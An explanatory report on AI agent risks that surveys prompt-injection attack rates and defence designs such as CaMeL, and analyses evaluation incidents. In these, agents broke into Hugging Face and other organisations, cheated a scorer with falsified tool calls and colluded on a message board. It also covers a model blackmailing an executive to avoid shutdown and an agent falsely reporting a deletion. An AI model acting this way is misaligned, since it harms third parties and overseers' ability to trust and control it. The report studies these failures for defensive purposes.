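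Attackers can also try more than once. In a coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of its attempts worked against Opus 5, but at least one worked in 13 of the scenarios. Scanning the incoming text reduced that number to four. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't practise on their target's exact setup and risk detection if they keep trying. But a scammer can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost, and needs it to work on only a few of them.

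Anthropic and other developers built a separate benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and US. On it, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat but 3.77% of those hidden in content. This difference is a reason to measure attacks through content separately.

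These are large improvements. In Gray Swan's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100 (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that companies are getting much better at blocking specific cases (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). OpenAI has also acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*).

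Independent researchers have still found attacks that work. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an injection that ran an attacker's code through both Claude Code and Codex with their automatic checks switched on. It worked on Sonnet 5, among other models, though Sonnet 5 had resisted all 720 of Trajectory Labs' attempts. The security researcher Johann Rehberger claims that another attack works 80% of the time against Opus 5 with the approval classifier. But Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's correction that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed hostile instructions. Neither result gives a success rate across many kinds of attack, but each shows that attacks can succeed elsewhere even if none succeeded in a particular test.

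### Meta's Rule of Two

Because no model resists every injection, some designs try to limit what a successful injection can do. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a broader version of Willison's conditions. It allows an agent at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

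The rule protects private data well. If an agent reads a stranger's email and the owner's payment history but can't send anything, it can't leak what it reads. The rule also allows an agent to research a purchase on unfamiliar websites and place an order, as long as it has no access to private data or sensitive systems. But combining untrusted input with the power to change things is risky even without private data, since an injection could make the agent order the wrong goods.

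The invoice agent has all three properties, so under the rule its owner would have to approve its payments, but people often approve requests without checking them properly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests less drastic limits, such as accepting email only from trusted senders or sending it only to approved recipients. Limiting senders would stop most strangers, but a scammer who broke into Harlow Print's mailbox could still get through, and the agent couldn't handle a new supplier's first bill.

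If the rule applies to each session separately, memory creates a gap. An agent could read untrusted email on Monday, when it can't make payments, and save a note planted by that email. On Friday, it could read the note and make a payment without reading any untrusted email. Both sessions would obey the rule, even though the email could have influenced the payment. To close the gap, the software would have to treat notes based on untrusted content as untrusted too.

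Some other products work in ways that fit Meta's rule. OpenAI's Dots, for example, can't send messages during their background research. Some companies also offer a mode in which an agent browses without the user's logins, so it can't reach private accounts. Muse, however, can have all three properties when a user connects a mailbox, and relies on Sentinel and the user's approval for sensitive actions.

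### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows an agent to have all three properties but restricts what untrusted text can influence. A model first turns the user's request into a short program, before it has seen any untrusted data. A special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks tool calls against security rules. For a Harlow Print bill, the program might look like this:

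```
email   = latest_email(sender="Harlow Print")       # untrusted
bill    = extract(email, ["amount", "reference"])   # untrusted
account = saved_account("Harlow Print")             # trusted
send_transfer(account, bill.amount, bill.reference)
```

In the second line, a separate model with no tools reads the email and returns the amount and reference. Hidden text could make it return the wrong values, but it couldn't add a fifth line that forwards the owner's email. A rule could also require the account number to come from the owner's records, and the interpreter would enforce it however persuasive the email was. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this protection comes from code and doesn't depend on detecting the attack.

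CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the data are correct. If the hidden text made the second model report €980 when the owner owed €480, the program would pay the right supplier the larger sum. A rule that compares the amount with earlier bills would prevent this, but someone has to anticipate the problem and write the rule.

The design works best when the user's request determines the steps, as in "Pay the latest Harlow Print bill", which is easy to turn into a program. A request like "Deal with anything urgent in my inbox" is much harder, because the right steps depend on what the emails contain. A program can include branches, but only for situations the first model anticipated.

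Christodorescu and colleagues add that CaMeL needs tools with a clear meaning. A rule can easily refer to the account and amount in `send_transfer`, but a browser agent may only request a click at a point on the screen, which could pay a bill on one page and close a window on another. They describe ceLLMate, a research system that tries to solve this by applying rules to the messages a browser sends to websites, though it needs cooperation from the people who run those sites.

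Microsoft has developed FIDES, a related design that labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is and checks those labels at each step. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it alongside Microsoft's other defences against injection. It is unclear how widely companies use CaMeL or FIDES in the agents they sell. Willison notes that such designs are for developers and don't help people who combine tools from different sources themselves. He advises those users to avoid giving any one agent all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

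## Do agents take harmful actions that nobody asked for?

CaMeL and similar designs make it harder for strangers to control an agent, but an agent can also cause harm that neither its owner nor an attacker asked for. Suppose the owner of the invoice agent writes "clear the overdue bills", and the agent pays Harlow Print €1,400 for an order she is disputing. It splits the amount into two payments of €700, so neither triggers a request for her approval.

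The owner's bank statement would look the same under any of three explanations. The agent may have *misread the task*, taking "clear" to include disputed bills and splitting the payment only because the order came in two parts. It may have *overstepped its permission*, splitting the payment to avoid the approval rule and finish the job. Or it may have *pursued an aim the owner doesn't share*, such as making its own record look good so that she won't replace it.

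To tell these explanations apart, someone has to change the situation and run the agent again.

| What changes | Misreading the task | Overstepping permission | Pursuing another aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner states clearly that the action isn't allowed | The agent stops | It may continue | It may continue, especially if it expects nobody to notice |
| The agent gets an allowed way to finish the task | It may still make the mistake | It takes the allowed way | It still causes harm if that serves the other aim |
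| The action no longer helps with the task | It stops if it notices | It stops | It continues |

The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because the reasoning a model writes out as it works, called the *chain of thought*, doesn't always show why it acted.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Hundreds of them instead broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

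*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its products or customers' data. Its monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

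Misreading the task explains little of this. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the test, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. One agent reasoned that the attack "is outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

The evidence fits much better with agents overstepping their permissions in order to finish a task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already worked out their secret string by cheating, but they had read the test's published description and inferred that a scorer would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version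 of the scorer didn't check how agents got the string, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some of the behaviour is harder to explain this way. Several agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. The test didn't require this, but other agents asked for volunteers and sometimes pressed them to go through with it. OpenAI suspects that the agents' tendency to collaborate came from training in which agents work together on one task. Helping other agents cheat is arguably an aim that OpenAI didn't share, although the goal was still to pass the test. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

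The agents also hid less from people than one would expect if they had a secret aim. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, but these were obvious, small-scale tests, and the agents' stated reason for tampering was to fool the scorer. They often wrote about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving humans. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered reporting what was happening, and none of them reported it. A few agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical.

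The investigation had serious limits. It lasted six days, on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact what the investigators published. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They didn't examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to answer both questions.

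### Anthropic's models in misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the original search had missed.

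All four happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside firm. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

| Model | Real consequence | How the model treated signs that its target was real |
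|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and user data from a company and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then got into a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded at first that it was in a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised the target was real |

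In July, Anthropic thought the models had mostly misunderstood where they were, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew that interpretation, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence it received. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run, without the preceding history, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to conclude that the results came from a real system. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue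 the task.

So a simple misreading doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did. But it eventually stopped, which is evidence that it wasn't trying to cause damage. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents.

Opus 4.7's behaviour was closer to a misreading of the situation. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It was still reckless, since it attacked a company it recognised as real and almost never questioned whether it was allowed to. The internal model looked the most responsible in July because it stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the later reruns, so it may have stopped in July by chance.

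The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that these cases reveal a problem with a test supplier, not four independent model failures. Four incidents with the same supplier are weaker evidence than four unrelated ones. But the faulty configuration explains only how the models reached the internet, not why Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number so that it could open an account and publish its software.

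### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent harmed someone's reputation outside any security test. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the chart-drawing library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an OpenClaw agent because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

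The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The owner claimed that they neither told the agent to write the post nor read it before publication. But the agent's standing instructions were to have strong opinions and not back down. If this account is true, the owner made the agent combative and left it free to publish, but did not suggest attacking Shambaugh.

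This case doesn't clearly fit any one of the three explanations. The agent may have been trying to pressure Shambaugh into accepting its code, or it may have applied "don't back down" in a way its owner hadn't intended. Rerunning the agent with different instructions could help to decide between these possibilities, but nobody has published such a test.

### Experiments

Incidents show that agents can take harmful actions nobody asked for, and experiments can measure how often this happens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made one such measurement by accident. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a security test. AISI counted 19 of these actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs are independent.

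The model again had no cyber safeguards, but this time the testers had given it internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A configuration mistake therefore can't explain these actions.

AISI also tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a complete simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in September. Astra's higher rate may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to attack, because Sol may have tried and failed more often. In OpenAI's simulated office work, Astra had fewer misaligned outcomes than Sol, so a model's ranking can depend on the type of task.

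Anthropic recreated parts of the summer's incidents to compare its models. In a simulated version of the misconfigured test, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so their behavior on the real internet is hard to predict.

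*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known experiment on agents that pursue aims their users don't share. Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The models almost never misbehaved without a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals, which suggests that these conditions caused the blackmail.

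But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The model may also have been continuing an obviously dramatic story, though there is some evidence against this: Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models almost never blackmail anyone in this test. They may have become safer, but they may also have learned to recognise the scenario, which has been public since June 2025.

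In a more recent test covering a wider range of jobs, *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents through 1,072 simulated scenarios and judged 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average. They distinguish agents that misunderstand the user from agents that pursue the wrong goal or exceed their authority. However, another model played a user who pressured the agent to do something unsafe, so the 47.1% doesn't measure how often agents cause harm unprompted.

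In one scenario, an agent handling building permits finds that a fire-safety inspection is still outstanding. The user mentions a deadline, asks the agent not to review everything again, and then tells it to update the permit. The agent records that every inspection has passed. This is harmful, but the user came close to asking for it, so the 47.1% figure is better evidence of whether agents give in to bad requests than of whether they cause harm unprompted. The sample also includes older models such as GPT-4o mini.

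The study's most useful result is that warning the agent reduced unsafe behaviour in most categories. Jia and colleagues ran every scenario twice, once telling the agent that it was trusted to work independently and once telling it that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited.

### Could this happen in ordinary use?

An ordinary owner probably won't see anything like the Hugging Face attack. In the security incidents, developers had removed safeguards, told agents to break into something, and set many impossible tasks. Someone who wants her bills paid does none of this. When OpenAI ran models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell, by a factor of more than 100 in the largest case. The tasks were still about hacking, so this is strong evidence that the setting matters.

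Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside security testing, and found no other case as severe as its four incidents. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

On the other hand, the incidents may be rare mainly because the conditions that produce them are rare. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but Mythos 5 misbehaved in most runs once Anthropic recreated those conditions. Milder versions of the conditions are common in everyday work. A task may be temporarily impossible because a bank's website is down or a password is missing, and few owners list every system that their agent must leave alone.

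The tendency may also come from training, in which case it would remain in the model wherever people use it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were possible to cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations, but the company suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the real incidents involving its models. OpenAI found that complex cheating increased during a training run for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

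The safeguards in commercial products would have helped in some cases but not all. Claude Code's approval classifier would have blocked two of Anthropic's three main incidents. A separate monitor that reads the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. OpenAI's hundredfold improvement doesn't apply to people who run a model in OpenClaw or their own harness.

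The developers also did not anticipate these incidents. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

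A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report took a milder view, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may well be true, but the company still had to remove intruders from its servers.

There is much stronger evidence that agents exceed their permissions to finish a task than that they have aims of their own. In ordinary use, this will probably look more like a coding agent deleting something in its way than like a break-in. In a small share of flagged Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found serious harm that users hadn't explicitly requested, although some of it may have been accidental.

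### What the developers changed

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models on higher-risk tasks for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026). Anthropic also stopped outside security tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for them.

OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the attack and is isolating its test environments more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. OpenAI says that if this monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for clarification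 when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to check that every task is solvable, specify which systems are in scope, and write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording became false when someone misconfigured the test and left the internet connection open, but an instruction not to use the internet would still have applied.

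These changes mostly protect companies' tests and training, so people who run their own agents have to set comparable limits themselves. It is too early to know how well the changes work. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, who may share confidential information.

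## What changes when agents deal with other agents?

Ordinary owners may soon need agents that distrust instructions from other agents. OpenAI has been training its models to do this since the Hugging Face intrusion. If Harlow Print gives its billing to an agent, the owner's invoice agent will be dealing with that agent, and perhaps nobody at either firm will read their messages.

### How trouble spreads

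An agent can accept another agent's mistake as fact. Suppose one agent reads bills and another pays them. The first misreads a blurry €480 as €430 and reports "Harlow Print, €430, checked". The second receives only this report, not the scan, so it has nothing to check the figure against and pays €50 too little.

Agents can also pass on hostile instructions. A scammer might hide text in a bill that makes the invoice agent add a paragraph of instructions to every email it sends. Harlow Print's agent would then receive the paragraph from a long-standing customer, so letting it read email only from trusted senders wouldn't help.

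Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If Harlow Print changes its invoice layout and puts last month's balance where the total used to be, a few people might pay the wrong amount. But if 200 customers use agents built on the same model, all 200 might pay it on the same day.

Agents can react to each other faster than people can intervene. Suppose a shop's agent orders more paper whenever the price rises, because it expects a shortage, and the supplier's agent raises the price by 5% whenever orders rise. After 20 rounds, the price is 1.05<sup>20</sup> ≈ 2.65 times as high. If each agent responds within a minute, this takes at most 40 minutes. People would take much longer, and one of them would probably ask why the price kept rising.

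### How much are ten checkers worth?

Suppose ten agents check every payment and each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a particular fault is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If the agents are identical, they all miss the same 10%. Real agents are somewhere in between. In the middle row of this table, half of each agent's misses are faults that all the agents miss, and the rest are independent.

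| Faults that every checker misses | One checker | Two checkers | Ten checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10% | 1% | 0.00000001% |
| Half of the misses shared | 10% | 5.3% | 5% |
| Identical misses | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a shared blind spot, the second checker nearly halves the misses, but the next eight add almost nothing.

Even people and models can miss the same things, which is partly why human review added little to the approval classifier in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

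*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured shared errors among agents that bet on the answers to 50 questions. Between agents running on the same model, the errors had a correlation *ρ* of about 0.68, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. A group of *N* such agents is worth as much as

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Ten agents are therefore worth about 1.4, and even a hundred would be worth less than 1.5. A market of ten honest agents got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

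Agents that use models from different companies may still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Some answers may also have been in the training data. Agents that check invoices can look up the right answer, so they may share fewer errors.

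Shared errors can also harm the people whom agents assess. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a scoring rule that seems best to each organisation can leave society worse off when they all use it. For example, a new supplier loses one customer if that customer's agent wrongly rejects her invoices as suspicious, but she may lose her business if all her customers' agents use the same model.

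### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how six OpenClaw agents behave when people try to break them. Twenty AI researchers probed the agents for two weeks in early 2026. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had email, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. The agents talked to their owners, to other people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

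Many failures involved only one agent. One refused to reveal a social security number but handed over the full email that contained it. Another, Ash, detected from the user ID that someone on Discord was impersonating its owner by using the owner's display name. But in a new private chat, it accepted the same person as its owner and deleted its own memory files on request.

In another case, hostile instructions spread from one agent to others. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash emailed another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the link with a third agent without being told to. Shapira and colleagues don't report that the third agent obeyed the rules, so this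 case doesn't show that hostile instructions will control every agent they reach. In a different test, an agent refused to post a disguised message that would have told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address.

Ash also made the kind of false report that another agent might accept as fact. It said it had deleted a confidential email, but it had only wiped its own email setup, and its owner found the email still in the mailbox.

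To test for runaway exchanges, a researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to keep answering each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and, without being asked, designed a protocol for working together. But the exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, fewer than one OpenClaw heartbeat can use with a full conversation. Flux's owner had shut it down after an earlier loop alarmed him, but a person turned out to have been prompting the agents every few messages in that loop.

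One example of each failure is enough to show that it can happen. The study can't show how often these failures happen, and it wasn't designed to. The researchers did not document every failed attempt, and several tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents also had unusually wide permissions. OpenClaw's timers often failed, so people started most of the actions, and the agents usually asked for instructions even when their owners had told them to work independently. The study is therefore much better evidence of what hostile people can make agents do than of what agents do to each other when nobody provokes them.

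### Agents that buy and sell

When agents trade, one can lose money to another without any attack or malfunction. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. Each customer wanted certain items, such as dishes from a restaurant, and certain features, such as live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. The researchers scored each purchase as

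*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a dinner is worth $40 to a customer and costs $18, she gains $22. If the restaurant lacks the live music she asked for, she loses $18.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

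The agents also favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast businesses, but the smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, with agents accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The preference doesn't harm the customer if the offers are equally good. But when a better offer might arrive second, businesses have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve their food.

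In a test of 2025 models, some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews or injected instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these, but injected instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. Current agents may do better, and the test gave the models no chance to learn from a bad purchase.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without asking anyone to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The employees exchanged the actual goods.

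In separate trial runs, Anthropic randomly assigned some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their trading agent and gave the others Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. The employees were trading small items with colleagues, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But people who review their agent's deals may not notice that a better agent would have got them a better price.

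### What was really happening on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, seemed to provide evidence of how agents behave in large numbers. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos against humanity.

Moltbook soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each. Wiz got these figures from a database that the site had left open to anyone. It also found that a simple program could register any number of agents, and that people could post as agents because the site didn't check whether a poster was an AI.

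Registrations kept growing, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows that Moltbook claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage. But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted only about 185,000 active agents in the site's first eight months. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the site as having no human users in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with Wiz's findings.

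In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used posting times to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook was directed by people. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook on a timer, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A person can prompt it at any time, which can make the gaps less regular. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, one hour and 14.5 hours give a score above 1.5. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

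Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

These percentages are rough, because an agent can post irregularly without any human help. An agent that posts at random after one check in ten will score about √0.9 ≈ 0.95, almost high enough to count as human-influenced, and the site's 44-hour shutdown could push its score past that threshold. A person can also write posts and have a program publish them on a schedule. Li also looked for promotional language and at who owned the accounts, but neither correlated with posting times, so they don't confirm the classification. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces can't separate human prompting from autonomy. Wiz's findings rule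 out a society of 1.5 million independent agents, but there is no reliable figure for the share of posts that people directed.

Moltbook also provides some evidence about how agents affect each other. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents and found that hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies, but that agents usually disengaged before a quarrel escalated. Hostile instructions may be a bigger problem. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory analysis that found them in 2.6% of the site's content. At that rate, an agent that reads 40 randomly chosen items has a 65% chance of encountering at least one. Wiz could also edit existing posts, so an attacker could have added hostile instructions to a popular one.

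### When are several agents safer than one?

Dividing a job among agents can limit the damage from a mistake or an attack. For example, the owner could give one agent access only to her mailbox and another access only to her bank account. An instruction injected into an emailed bill would then reach only the mailbox agent, which can't make payments.

This works only if code enforces the permissions and, as in CaMeL, restricts what the first agent can pass on. If that agent can write free text, it can pass on the hostile instruction too. The agents must also have no other way to communicate, such as a shared memory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work alone, but they found somewhere to leave each other messages.

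Agents can also sometimes catch each other's mistakes, even when they share a model. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later discussed the request, Doug warned Mira that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira became more cautious.

Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the owner on Discord, where an impostor would have given the same answer. They then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation.

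A second checker therefore needs its own evidence. If an email announces a new account number for Harlow Print, the checker should compare it with past payments or have the owner phone the firm, because rereading the email won't show whether the number is genuine. Using a different model may also help, but perhaps less than expected.

The owner also has to decide what happens when the checkers disagree. Under majority rule, nine checkers with the same blind spot can outvote the one that found the fault. Letting any checker block a payment avoids this but causes more false alarms. If ten independent checkers each wrongly object to 1% of good payments, together they block almost 10% of them, and the owner has to review those herself.

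## Could such loops cause a catastrophe?

If agents at 200 firms all pay the wrong amount on the same day, banks and suppliers can sort it out. A catastrophe would be harm on the scale of many deaths, or the long loss of something that millions of people depend on, such as electricity. The argument that agents could cause one has four premises:

1. *Capability*: agents can complete long harmful tasks.
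2. *Access*: people give them access to systems that matter.
3. *Oversight*: human review is too thin or too slow to stop them.
4. *Containment*: the damage spreads faster than anyone can contain it.

The four premises aren't independent, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. An agent that is good enough at hacking can take access that nobody gave it, and it may also act too fast for reviewers. If each premise has an even chance of being true, multiplying gives 0.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 6%, but if a single skill determined whether they were all true, the probability of all four would be 50%.

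In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to all such figures. Nobody has similar past events to count or a precise model to calculate from, so estimates vary enormously between forecasters. They are right that the numbers are mostly personal judgement, but the evidence is clearly better for some premises than for others.

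### Which premise is weakest?

The capability premise has strong support, at least for hacking. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, tasks get almost six times as long in a year, compared with less than three times at the eight-month doubling AISI had estimated in November. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

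Attackers can also use less reliable agents than honest users can. An agent that paid only 10% of bills correctly would be useless, but one that breaks into 10% of its targets has a 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96% chance of getting into at least one of 30, if the attempts are independent. Failed attempts may alert defenders, though, and breaking into a company's servers is much easier than keeping a country's electricity off for weeks.

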